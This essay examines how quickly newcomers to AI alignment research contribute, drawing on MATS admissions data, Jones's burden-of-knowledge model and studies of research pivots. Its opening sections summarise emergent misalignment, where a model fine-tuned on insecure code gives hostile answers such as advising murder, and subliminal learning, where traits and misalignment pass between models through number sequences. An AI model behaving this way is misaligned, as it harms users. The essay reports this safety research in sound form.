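In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It has become a research topic of its own, which makes it a good example of newcomers founding a line of research.

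Betley made the discovery after one to two years in the field. But he had worked as a software developer for more than ten years before moving to AI safety in 2023, according to the MATS profile *Jan Betley*. He also went through the ARENA and Astra Fellowship training programmes.

In *Finding Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley credits luck for much of the discovery. His team had already submitted a different paper, on whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. They decided to add more experiments before releasing it, and Betley returned to one about insecure code that had failed earlier. While trying out the trained model, he asked it how aligned it was with human values, though he can't say why he asked. The model rated itself much lower than the original model had rated itself. A colleague, Anna Sztyber, suggested testing whether it really was misaligned, and after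 some more questions it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

The question that the team eventually settled on gets a misaligned answer only about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in ten tries is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Betley doesn't remember the original wording or how many times he asked, so nobody can work out the real odds. But someone with the same training could easily have tried the question a few times, seen nothing strange and gone back to the first paper.

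Subliminal learning, another surprising result, was published in July 2025. A "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too, as long as both started from the same base model. Misalignment can spread the same way. Anthropic lists the paper among its fellows' projects. If work began when Anthropic matched its first fellows with projects in March 2025, the paper took about four months.

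The first author, Alex Cloud, had far more than four months of preparation. He had a PhD in statistics and had done applied research on reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon (MATS, *Alex Cloud*). He had also been first author of a 2024 paper in the area, on controlling which parts of a network learn what (dblp, *Alex Cloud*). His co-authors on subliminal learning included Betley, Sztyber and several established safety researchers.

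The third paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., June 2025), built on the work of Betley's team, who had seen emergent misalignment most clearly in GPT-4o. The open models Betley's team trained were harder to study. The best of them gave misaligned answers only 6 per cent of the time, and a third of all its answers were incoherent. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. These models were misaligned up to 40 per cent of the time and coherent 99 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, small enough to study with little compute.

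Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and Mia Taylor were MATS fellows when they created the data and ran the experiments. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, both of DeepMind, gave guidance and feedback. The paper shows that newcomers can lead useful work within months of a discovery, though these three didn't have to find the phenomenon themselves. One reader questioned how much they had added, since a stronger effect is less surprising with bad medical advice, which is much closer to the test questions than insecure code is. Turner, Soligo and colleagues replied that going from a wrong vitamin recommendation to advising someone to murder her husband is still a considerable leap.

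### Who gets in, and what they already know

Publishing a paper several months after joining a programme is fast, but programme participants are not typical newcomers. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers among 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent. Other programmes are just as selective. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* uses its organisers' own estimate in the title.

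An acceptance rate can fall just because more people apply, so a low one doesn't prove that the successful applicants are better than before. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose from 878 for winter 2024–25 to 2,210 for summer 2026. The low rate does mean that the publication figures leave out roughly 19 in every 20 applicants. Some of them presumably entered the field by another route, while others may have given up. Researchers could learn more by following the 63 people on the 2026 waiting list, who came close to getting in, and comparing them with the fellows.

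MATS also selects for earlier training. For its experimental track in 2026, it gave each applicant a score of

0.50·*m*·*R* + 0.35·*T* + 0.15·*S*,

where *R* stands for research skills, *T* for technical execution and *S* for soft skills. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the research they want to do, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose two people both get 80 out of 100 for everything. The one with directly relevant experience scores 80 overall, while the one from a distant field scores 64. Only about 600 people with the highest scores went on to the stage where mentors choose.

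Time already spent on AI safety made much less difference. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tested how well it predicted whether at least one mentor would want an applicant, and found an AUROC of 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The measure is crude, since somebody who read one article in 2020 could claim six years. But an inherited burden would produce this pattern, because alignment's own literature is quick to learn and mentors therefore look for skills that take longer to learn and that people usually acquire elsewhere.

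It is less clear which of those skills matter most. According to MATS (2026), applicants' scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors later rated their work. Coding may still be essential, because if MATS admits only people who code well enough for the job, the remaining differences in coding ability may not matter much.

Entry takes considerable preparation, although neither programme requires a PhD and Anthropic doesn't ask for earlier machine-learning experience. Anthropic's advertisement asked for fluent Python and a strong technical background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. A three-year European bachelor's degree nominally takes at least 4,500 hours, fourteen times the upper estimate for Nanda's first two stages. Among applicants for the winter 2026 MATS cohort, 36 per cent had a master's degree and 28 per cent were at doctoral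 level. Like the fast movers that 80,000 Hours described, these people had done much of the learning before the period that the estimates cover.

Mentors save newcomers time too. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. A good mentor can suggest a question, explain a confusing result and push a fellow to abandon a failing project. A mentor with ten years' experience who meets a fellow for an hour a week over four months can pass on some of that experience in about 17 hours. Newcomers' ability to start contributing this quickly depends on experienced researchers having time to mentor them.

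However, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24 per cent of that cohort might have done alignment research alone without the programme, and 13 per cent might have done it with another mentor. Those people had probably already overcome the first difficulties. MATS may have made them faster or better, but including them would make its newcomers seem quick to contribute even if the programme had no effect.

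The data also cover mostly experimental work. Of the 126 people who received MATS offers for summer 2026, 107 had applied to the experimental track and 36 to the theoretical one, with some applying to both. Anthropic's fellows all work on experimental questions. One would-be MATS applicant, with no PhD and no coding skills, had a very hard time finding a mentor who would let a newcomer spend their time just thinking about intelligence. The figures therefore give little information about how long theorists take to contribute, and the argument for a heavy burden is strongest for theory.

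### Study first, or start with a problem?

Wentworth's syllabus would have newcomers collect ideas from two dozen subjects before they know which will matter. Nanda would have them start on a problem and study what it requires. He also thinks newcomers spend too long comparing research areas, and that they would learn more about whether an area suits them by working on a small project for a weekend.

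People who start early often repeat old ideas. Nanda lists this as a common mistake in interpretability, and warns that newcomers who have followed the field from afar tend to have outdated ideas about what is promising. His most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, ideally ones that people can recognise. Researchers, including Nanda, published many papers that made small improvements to the method or applied it to another task. He now thinks more papers like these add little, though he still finds the method useful as a tool.

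Reading more would prevent some repetition, since a literature search can show that somebody has already run an experiment. It helps less with fads, because newcomers see many recent papers on a technique as a good reason to write another, and researchers rarely publish that they have lost interest in one. Novices also tend to become confident in a research direction before they can tell a bad one from a good one. Nanda thinks that mistake is worth making once or twice, preferably in a project that lasts only a few days.

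Starting with a problem works best when experiments give quick answers. A theorist may get no warning of a mistake. Somebody who had never met Löb's theorem could spend months on the two FairBots and wrongly conclude that they stay stuck forever, without ever realizing that a course in logic would help. But studying the literature for longer wouldn't obviously have led anyone to emergent misalignment. Experts whom Betley's team surveyed before publishing found the result highly unexpected.

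Short programs also affect which problems newcomers choose. After looking at the fellows' posters in 2025, one MATS mentor thought a large majority had chosen rather shallow investigations, but granted that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. Fellows need results that employers can see, so they choose projects they can finish in twelve weeks. They contribute quickly partly because they avoid problems that would take longer. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly sitting and thinking about AI safety, producing only some blog posts, and believed this had encouraged deeper thinking later. For a new group of MATS fellows, the mentor picked people who seemed happy to do the same.

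## What does the economic model of the burden of knowledge predict for such a field?

Newcomers to alignment can start sooner by learning less, but then they need to work with someone who knows the rest. Jones's model of the burden of knowledge addresses this tradeoff by predicting how broadly people would train in fields of different depths if they could freely choose what to study and whom to work with. Its comparison between fields depends on an assumption that doesn't hold for alignment.

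People face this choice because knowledge keeps growing while their capacity to learn doesn't. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, counted 941,000 journal articles from 2006, and the yearly number was doubling about every 13 years. If each researcher can absorb only a fixed number of articles, the share of the literature they know halves every 13 years. Article counts exaggerate the problem, since many articles add little and needn't be read. But Einstein had already remarked in 1932 that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *AI in Research & Development*).

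### The circle of knowledge

The model represents all knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. Electronics, biochemistry and economics are each a stretch of the circle. Depth, *D*, is how much there is to learn at any point before reaching the knowledge frontier. In the basic version of the model, *D* is the same at every point.

Each innovator picks a starting point and learns everything within a distance *b* to its right. This distance is the innovator's breadth. Somebody with *b* = 1 has mastered the whole circle, like the Renaissance man in the paper's title, while somebody with *b* = 0.1 has mastered a tenth of it. The amount of knowledge learned is breadth times depth, and the cost of the education is

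*E* = (*bD*)^ε

where ε is a positive number. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. If ε is 2, it costs four times as much. An extended version of the model adds the income that people lose while they study, and the main results stay the same.

Once educated, innovators get ideas at random. The breadth of knowledge an idea needs, *k*, varies from one idea to the next. An innovator with breadth *b* can carry out an idea alone if *k* is no larger than *b*, which happens with probability *F*(*b*). Otherwise the innovator recruits the smallest team that covers the necessary stretch of the circle. This team has *k*/*b* members, rounded up. For example, if an idea needs a breadth of 0.6 and everyone has a breadth of 0.25, *k*/*b* is 2.4, so the team has three people.

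Jones's real-life example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he was probably the only person at the time who did.

The model makes teamwork look easier than it is, because it assumes that people can find teammates without effort or expense and get their help without pay. Jones notes that if large teams were hard or expensive to assemble, people with narrow expertise would abandon more of their broad ideas. For example, an alignment researcher who doesn't know any cryptographers might drop an idea that needs cryptography. In that case the burden of knowledge would show up as work that nobody attempts, which is much harder to count than authors on a paper.

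### Deeper fields have larger teams, but not longer training

Jones compares fields by giving each one its own circle with its own depth. In the model, people in deeper fields study for as long as everyone else but master a narrower part of their field.

The explanation starts with what innovators earn. Leaving out terms that are the same for everyone, an innovator's lifetime income from ideas is

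*V* = *A* × *b*^β × *L*^(−σ)

Here *A* measures how rich the field is in opportunities, and *L* is the number of people with the same specialty. The exponent β is positive because knowing more gives people more facts and methods to combine. The exponent on *L* is negative because people who work on the same thing partly duplicate each other's discoveries.

Increasing breadth by 1 per cent raises income by about β per cent and the cost of education by about ε per cent. Innovators therefore keep broadening their education until the extra income only just pays for the extra cost, which happens when

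β*V* = ε*E*, or *E* = (β/ε) × *V*.

Depth doesn't appear in this equation, so people spend the same fraction of their income on education whatever their field. They can choose which field to enter, so if one field pays better after education costs, more people join it until crowding makes incomes equal again. Everyone therefore buys the same amount of education, which covers less of the circle in a deeper field.

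Suppose ε is 1, everyone studies for 10 units of time, and *k* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Breadth is then 10/*D*. In a field of depth 20, people have a breadth of 0.5. Half of the ideas need one person and half need two, so the average team has 1.5 members. In a field of depth 40, breadth is 0.25. Equal shares of the ideas need one, two, three and four people, so the average team has 2.5 members. The deeper field has larger teams even though people in both fields study for the same time.

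People in the deeper field have fewer ideas because they each know a smaller part of it, but less competition makes up for this. If β and σ are both 0.5 and the two fields offer the same opportunities, income depends on breadth divided by the number of people in a specialty. Halving breadth therefore leaves income unchanged if each specialty also has half as many people.

In US patent data, inventors got their first patent at an average age of about 29 in nearly all of 36 technological categories. But the average number of inventors per patent ranged from 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs.

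The ages are weaker evidence than the team sizes. Jones counted only inventors whose first patent came between the ages of 23 and 33, to avoid mistaking an older inventor's later patent for a first one. But this range limits how much the average age can vary, and it excludes anyone who needed until 40 to learn a very deep field.

Team sizes can also differ for reasons unrelated to knowledge, such as expensive equipment, cheap communication or generous authorship rules. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate the effect of knowledge from these other causes. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead of the West in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, but their government kept much of their work secret. After the collapse, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly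 had much more to learn in those subfields but not much more in others.

Agrawal and colleagues compared papers by non-Soviet mathematicians in the 20 years before and after 1990. The average number of authors rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in subfields where Soviet work was strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the rest. After allowing for other differences between the subfields, they estimated the extra growth in team size at 8 per cent. Authors in the affected subfields also cited more Soviet work and specialised more. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition from immigrants probably doesn't explain it.

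This is good evidence that deeper knowledge leads to larger teams, but the effect is modest. The average team grew by 0.29 authors even where little Soviet knowledge arrived. If teams in the other subfields would have grown by the same amount anyway, the new knowledge accounts for only about a third of their 0.44-author increase.

### Long training is not proof of a heavy burden

Jones's model also predicts that people will get more education over time, even if knowledge doesn't get any deeper. As the economy grows, ideas become more valuable, so people have reason to train longer to have better ones. Longer doctorates are therefore weak evidence of a growing burden. Jones finds stronger evidence in inventors starting later in life while becoming more specialised. If the frontier of knowledge had not moved, people who mastered a smaller part of a field should have needed less education.

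However, people don't train for longer only because they can afford to. In his 2010 paper, Jones describes future Nobel laureates whose careers the world wars interrupted. They finished their degrees and made their great discoveries unusually late, apparently because they had to make up the training they had missed first.

Many applicants to MATS have advanced degrees. This could be because alignment requires that much knowledge, or because applicants are competing for valuable places. In the model, anyone who gets the education can enter a field, but MATS turns most applicants away. This gives people a reason to learn more than the work requires.

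Restricted entry also matters if alignment is full of easy discoveries. In the model, such a field would have a high *A* and would attract people until crowding offset its advantage. With σ at 0.5, a field with twice the opportunities would end up with four times as many people in each specialty. Alignment's small size doesn't show that its opportunities are poor, because a shortage of funding or mentors could keep people out of a very promising field.

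### Ideas that need more than one circle

Jones's comparison between fields assumes that every idea can be carried out within a single circle, so a chemist may need other chemists but never a philosopher. The work on lie detectors shows that this assumption fails for alignment. The basic model, which puts all subjects on one circle, doesn't fit alignment either. Each idea in that model covers one unbroken stretch of the circle, so an idea that used both deep learning and ethics would also need everything between them.

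Suppose instead that an idea needs 5 per cent of each of four fields, and that every researcher has studied only one of them. Then even someone who has mastered an entire field can't carry out the idea alone, and the team must have at least four people. But someone who had learned the right 5 per cent of each field could do it alone. The minimum team size therefore depends on whether people can train in small pieces of several fields, which Jones's innovators can't do.

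If they can, one way to adapt the model is to treat the young field as a new circle and add what it takes from its parents to its own depth. **The following is an illustration with invented numbers, and the formula is not Jones's:**

burden = own depth + *s*₁*D*₁ + *s*₂*D*₂ + …

Each *s* is the needed share of a parent field, and each *D* is that parent's depth. This is the earlier sum for learning time, with depth in place of years. Suppose the young field has a depth of 5 and four parents, each with a depth of 40. People again spend up to 10 on education, with ε at 1 and *k* spread evenly between 0 and 1.

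| Needed share of each parent | Burden | Breadth | Average team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 13 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 22% | 40 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 85 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 165 | 0.06 | 8.8 |

If the young field required no knowledge from its parent fields, a newcomer could master all of it by spending 5, half of what people elsewhere spend, and carry out every idea alone. People hope for this advantage when they enter a new field. At a needed share of 5 per cent, most of it remains. Newcomers spend the full 10, but they can carry out 77 per cent of their ideas alone.

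The young field becomes deeper than any one of its parents when 5 + 160*s* is more than 40, or when the needed share *s* is above about 22 per cent. Above that point, newcomers would find it easier to reach the frontier of mathematics than the frontier of the new field that borrows from it, even though the new field's own literature is only an eighth as deep.

The burden also grows with the number of parents, and can become large even if the share needed from each is very small. Going by the syllabuses for theorists, a theorist needs about 2 per cent of each subject. With four parents, that gives a burden of 8.2, which one person could learn in full. With 24 parents, the number of core subjects on John Wentworth's list, it gives 24.2, though the true figure would be lower because some of those subjects overlap.

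The model also doesn't allow for learning only the basics of a field, because anyone who learns part of a circle learns it all the way to the frontier. The people who built lie detectors didn't learn statistics this way, and most of what they needed was in a first-year course. A needed share can therefore be small because the work uses only a narrow part of a field, only the basics, or both. A researcher who needs a quarter of a subject, but only to a fifth of its depth, has a needed share of 5 per cent.

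Jones's prediction of equal education, however, depends on his assumption that β, the value of breadth, is the same in every field. A field that combines several others probably rewards breadth more than most. Suppose that ε is 1 and that innovators in every field must have an income of 10 left after paying for their education. If β is 0.5, they earn 20 and spend 10 on education. If β is 0.6 in the new field, they earn 25 and spend 15. A fairly small increase in β therefore raises education by half. For an interdisciplinary field, the model could predict longer training as well as larger teams.

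### When new ideas replace old ones

The argument so far assumes that knowledge only accumulates. Critics object that new ideas often replace or simplify old ones. For example, astronomers spent centuries refining Ptolemy's system, in which the planets move around the Earth on circles attached to other circles, and learning it well took years. Astronomy students no longer need to learn it because the Sun-centred system replaced it.

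Jones's model allows for this. It links depth to *X*, the productivity of the economy, which rises as people put new ideas to use:

*D* = *X*^δ

In Jones's model, δ can be positive or negative. When productivity quadruples, depth doubles if δ is 0.5 and halves if δ is −0.5. Jones connects a negative δ with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists abandon one framework for another. He thinks the patent evidence points to a growing burden, but he allows that a future revolution could simplify what people have to learn.

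Physics seems to have gone through such a period during the development of quantum mechanics. Future physics laureates did their prize-winning work younger, as Jones and Weinberg found, and also finished their doctorates younger. In the other Nobel sciences, both ages kept rising. Jones treats this as a natural experiment on the depth of knowledge, though not a clean one, because physics was also shifting towards theoretical work at the time.

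The usual reply to the objection is that whoever replaces a theory must still know it. Copernicus had to know Ptolemy's system extremely well to see what was wrong with it and to persuade other astronomers that his own was better. Only later students could skip it. In some fields, students still have to learn the older theory. Physicists learn Newton's mechanics before Einstein's because it is a very good approximation for most purposes.

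Werner Heisenberg is a problem for this reply, because he knew very little classical electromagnetism. But he had already worked on the older quantum theory of the atom, which his new mechanics replaced. His case therefore still fits a weaker version of the reply, that people who overturn a theory need to know the part they are overturning but may know surprisingly little about the rest of the field.

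A simplification of alignment research would help future newcomers more than present ones. If somebody finds a theory that makes half of today's methods unnecessary, later students can start from that theory, but the person who finds it will probably have had to learn many of those methods first.

### Models change every year, but mathematics does not

Whether alignment is more like astronomy after Copernicus or more like a field that keeps everything depends on which parent field one looks at.

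Mathematics keeps nearly all of its old results. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) compares when parts of mathematics were discovered with when British students learn them. Students learn arithmetic, which is about 4,000 years old, at the age of five to seven, algebra at 11 to 14, and calculus, which dates from the late seventeenth century, at 16 to 18. They don't learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, until a master's degree, and according to Mesoudi they still learn nothing more recent at that level.

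British children no longer learn to count in base 60, as the Babylonians did, but most old mathematics stays in the curriculum because each part depends on the parts before it. In Mesoudi's simulation, people have limited effort and must learn every step in a sequence before adding a new one. As the sequence gets longer, they have less effort left for new discoveries, until progress stops.

In Jones's model, innovators limit how much they have to learn by specialising, but specialising doesn't help much when later material depends on earlier material. A student can't skip algebra and go straight to the part of measure theory that a problem requires. Researchers therefore need to learn more mathematics than the theorem they finally use would suggest, as with Löb's theorem.

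Knowledge about particular AI models goes out of date much sooner. A researcher who learned in detail how one generation of language models behaves may have to recheck most of it on the next. Interest in a technique can also fade quickly, as when Neel Nanda lost interest in small improvements to sparse autoencoders. This helps newcomers, who can skip much of what people were learning two years ago.

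Newcomers also have less catching up to do, because the experts' knowledge of old AI models has lost value. But the newcomers' own knowledge will soon lose value in the same way. In Jones's model, people are educated once, at the start of their lives, and can use that education until they die, whereas researchers who work on current AI models have to keep learning.

A measure of how much alignment research relies on old knowledge would be useful. For physics, Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most-cited papers of each year and calculated the average age of the works those papers cited. The same calculation for alignment would probably underestimate the inherited burden, because alignment papers mostly cite recent work, and researchers who use logistic regression or linear algebra seldom cite the people who invented them.

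The pace of change in a field also affects whether breadth helps a researcher. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the opening of Soviet mathematics to compare specialists with generalists, who work across several areas. Generalists did best in slowly changing areas, where they could bring in ideas from elsewhere. When an area sped up, specialists gained the advantage because they could understand and use the new results more quickly. They were also in greater demand as collaborators.

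If this carries over to alignment, researchers who experiment on current models should specialise, while theorists who rely on mathematics and philosophy can be generalists. That roughly matches the advice newcomers already get from Nanda and Wentworth. But the generalists Teodoridis and colleagues studied were all mathematicians. Moving between two areas of mathematics requires much less learning than moving between mathematics and ethics, so the study may understate the drawbacks of being a generalist in alignment.

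The invented numbers from before illustrate how much newcomers would gain if deep learning became simpler. A theorist who needs 25 per cent of each of the four parents has a burden of 45. If the depth of deep learning fell by half, that burden would drop only to 40, because the other three parents would be as deep as before. An experimenter who needs 75 per cent of deep learning and 5 per cent of each of the others has a burden of 41, which the same change would reduce to 26.

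## What happens when researchers move into an unfamiliar field?

Many alignment researchers trained in one field and later moved to another, a move that Jones's model doesn't allow. A pivot is a researcher's move to an unfamiliar topic. If alignment's inherited burden is heavy, people who pivot into it should do worse at first than people who were already close to it. There is little data on this for alignment, but researchers have studied millions of pivots in other fields.

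### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured pivots in 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Jones was one of the team. They compared the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author had cited over the previous three years. Let *u* be a list of how often the author's recent papers cited each journal, and *v* the same list for the new paper. Then

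pivot size = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The fraction is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Suppose an author's recent papers cited a physics journal 30 times and a statistics journal 40 times, and the new paper cites the statistics journal 30 times and a biology journal 40 times. The pivot size is 1 − 1,200/2,500, or 0.52. If the new paper cited only the biology journal, the pivot size would be 1.

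Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 per cent were hits, compared with 2.2 per cent of those with the largest. Larger pivots were associated with lower hit rates in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields they could test. The penalty for larger pivots has also grown over time in most fields, as one would expect if Jones is right that people's expertise is narrowing.

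The true gap is probably wider, because many papers with large pivots are never published. Nearly all preprints with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only about two-thirds of those with the largest were. Counting the unpublished third as failures would lower the 2.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent.

The penalty could simply mean that weaker researchers pivot more. To check this, Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. The table uses papers from 2005 to 2010 and shows how much the chance of a hit falls between a pivot size of 0 and 1.

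| Papers compared | Fall in the chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| Papers by different researchers | 7.5 percentage points |
| Papers by the same researcher | 4.1 percentage points |
| Papers by the same researcher in the same journal | 3.1 percentage points |

Nearly half the gap comes from differences between people. Most of the rest remains between papers by the same person in the same journal, which have much the same readers. The drop from 4.1 to 3.1 is a rough estimate of how much of the penalty comes from being unknown to a new audience. The estimate may be too high, because weaker papers also tend to end up in weaker journals.

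People may also pivot when their old work is going badly. Retractions help avoid this problem because they push researchers out of a topic through no fault of their own. Hill and colleagues followed 18,505 researchers who had cited someone else's paper at least twice before it was retracted. Their average pivot size rose by 0.037 and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points, relative to similar researchers.

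This is good evidence that moving itself does some harm, but a retraction can hurt people in other ways, for instance by undermining results they had already built on the retracted paper. The team repeated the analysis with 843 psychologists who had relied on findings that later failed to replicate. These researchers moved less, by only 0.014, but their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. The sample is small, but if moving were the only cause, a smaller move should not have led to a larger drop.

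The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the benefits of pivoting might appear late and questioned the use of journals rather than fields. But the penalty looks similar after two, five and ten years of citations, and it remains when Hill and colleagues sort references into 154 fields. The reviewer also thought they had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, which is a stronger objection because their main measure looks back only three years. Someone who moves to a new field and stays there soon stops counting as a pivoter, whatever they later discover. The penalty applies to the period around the move, and the rest of the person's career could still go well.

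### A topic that was only months old

In early 2020, nobody could have spent years reading about COVID-19. If a short literature made a topic easy to enter, how far researchers moved from their earlier work to study COVID-19 should have mattered much less than usual.

Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from 2020 that mentioned the disease or the virus in their title or abstract. These papers were too recent to have collected many citations, so the team scored each by how often its journal had published hits between 2000 and 2019.

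Three authors illustrate how much pivots varied in size. One had studied a coronavirus in Ethiopian camels and then published on isolating the related virus that causes COVID-19, a pivot of 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and experimental influenza vaccines and then published on whether a COVID-19 vaccine would match the circulating variants, a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled crime and then published on forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

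Researchers who had moved further from their earlier work again published in less successful journals. This held for large and small teams, with or without new co-authors, and with or without a grant. Lack of effort or ability does not explain the pattern, since COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was normal for their field. In more than 80 per cent of fields, the people who wrote them also had better-cited earlier work than those who did not.

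The result is less consistent across fields than the overall penalty. Larger pivots were associated with worse placement in only 66 of the 111 fields with enough COVID-19 papers, or 59.5 per cent, compared with about half expected by chance. For other papers from 2020, the figure was 89.5 per cent. Some of the difference is probably noise, since a field needed only 20 papers to be included, but the penalty may also have been weaker for such a new topic.

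The simplest explanation for the penalty is an inherited burden. The literature on COVID-19 was short, but it drew on long literatures in virology, immunology and epidemiology, and a coronavirus specialist had already learned the relevant parts. Researchers had no time to retrain in 2020, so the case shows the penalty for working without the older knowledge but doesn't show what happens to people who spend a year or two acquiring it first.

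The crime researcher's case also shows that pivot size, which measures how far a person's reading has moved, can be a poor guide to how much they had to learn. The researcher had studied self-exciting processes, in which each event makes further events more likely, and these can model infections as well as burglaries. Someone who cites almost none of the same journals as before may still know much of the mathematics the new problem needs.

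### Combining fields in one paper

Alignment research also often combines several fields in a single project, as with tests for whether a model is lying. Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied this kind of work among 854 scientists at American research centres with links to industry. The scientists had written about 32,000 articles, and each article got a score from 0 to 1:

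interdisciplinarity = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the article's references that go to field *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is how similar fields *i* and *j* are, with 1 meaning identical. The sum covers every pair of fields, including each field paired with itself. If half of an article's references go to each of two fields, the score is (1 − *s*)/2. That is 0.10 for two similar fields with *s* = 0.8 and 0.45 for two distant fields with *s* = 0.1.

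Interdisciplinary scientists published less but were cited more. Leahey (2018), in *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*, reports that a 0.10 increase in a scientist's average interdisciplinarity score was associated with 9.6 per cent fewer papers over a career and 6.2 per cent more citations. In the 2015 draft, whose estimates differ slightly, a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity was predicted to have 24 papers and 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that did very well and more that nearly everyone ignored.

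The same researchers published less in years when they did more interdisciplinary work, so the cause isn't just that slower researchers choose such work. Peer review doesn't seem to be the cause. In two journals that published 711 of the articles, interdisciplinary papers spent no longer under review than other papers. Working papers that were eventually published were also more interdisciplinary than those that weren't.

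The delay seems to come earlier, while people are doing the research. Leahey and colleagues had survey answers about 68 recent collaborations, and researchers who had written more interdisciplinary papers described communication in the team as harder and less clear. With so few answers, the differences could be due to chance. But scientists who kept working with the same co-authors had a smaller penalty, as one would expect if team members gradually learn to understand each other.

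Scientists who published separate papers in different fields were more productive than average. Citing many fields didn't reduce output as long as the fields were close to each other, but combining distant ideas in the same paper slowed scientists down.

Leahey and David McBee interviewed 18 tenured scholars in English, history and philosophy who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. Sixteen mentioned the extra mental effort of integrating two fields, and 14 said the work took longer. A historian described having to learn how to learn in the new field. A philosopher had hoped for a mentor in mathematics but was turned away. He couldn't teach himself the material quickly enough, which left a gap in his publications.

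Eight of the 18 researchers said they had published less. Sixteen had trouble presenting their work to two audiences with different standards. A historian of Russian Jews had a recurring nightmare that each group of specialists would dismiss the work as belonging to the other.

These scholars mostly worked alone, had permanent jobs and had a year's funding to study, so their experience may not be typical. Even with that funding, they did not learn the new field quickly. Their experience is still a good guide to what a philosopher would face when learning enough deep learning to do alignment research.

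### Why both studies can be right

Hill and colleagues found that distance lowers citations, while Leahey and colleagues found that it raises them, but the two teams measured different distances. Hill's pivot size measures how far a paper is from the researcher's own earlier work, and Leahey's interdisciplinarity score measures how far apart the fields it cites are. A researcher who has written about machine learning and ethics for ten years can publish another paper on both that has a pivot size near 0 and a high interdisciplinarity score. A chemist's first economics paper, if it cites only economists, has a pivot size near 1 and a very low interdisciplinarity score.

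Hill and colleagues analysed papers from 2010 by pivot size and by how unusual their combinations of journals were. Papers with more unusual combinations were hits more often than others with the same pivot size, but papers with larger pivots were hits less often than others with equally unusual combinations. Earlier research had found that the most successful papers have mostly conventional combinations and a few unusual ones. Pivoters tend to supply the unusual combinations without the conventional ones, which suggests that combining fields works best for people who already know them.

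A newcomer to alignment often has to move into a new field and do interdisciplinary work at the same time. They would face the pivot penalty and publish slowly in the first few years, and the extra citations for interdisciplinary work might come only after they knew each field well.

### Do outsiders have an advantage?

Geoffrey Irving hopes that outsiders will notice what alignment researchers miss, and there are precedents for this. Physicists helped to found molecular biology, and psychologists changed how economists think about decisions. *Adapting to LLMs*, a 2025 paper on how scientists respond to language models, reviews the usual explanations for such successes, which are that outsiders are less bound by a field's conventions and have contacts elsewhere. It also notes that outsiders lack expertise and struggle to get recognition.

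Famous examples are a poor guide to the odds of success, because few people write histories of the physicists who moved to biology and found nothing. Hill and colleagues found that papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to reach the most-cited 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. This counts against the idea that large pivots are risky but occasionally very successful, in which case they should be common among the most-cited papers even though they do badly on average.

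Part of this penalty may be reasonable. An Undark article (2025) replying to the study argues that a cell biologist who wants to study linguistics has to learn its history and methods first, and that this should be hard.

Other studies have found benefits from switching. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature survey, includes Yang's 2025 analysis of 1.4 million scientists. Papers by scientists who switched topics more (by one standard deviation) were 39 per cent more likely to be disruptive. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on. The result could partly arise because newcomers cite sources that nobody in the new field knows. Later authors would then cite the newcomer but not those sources, and the paper would look disruptive even if it changed little.

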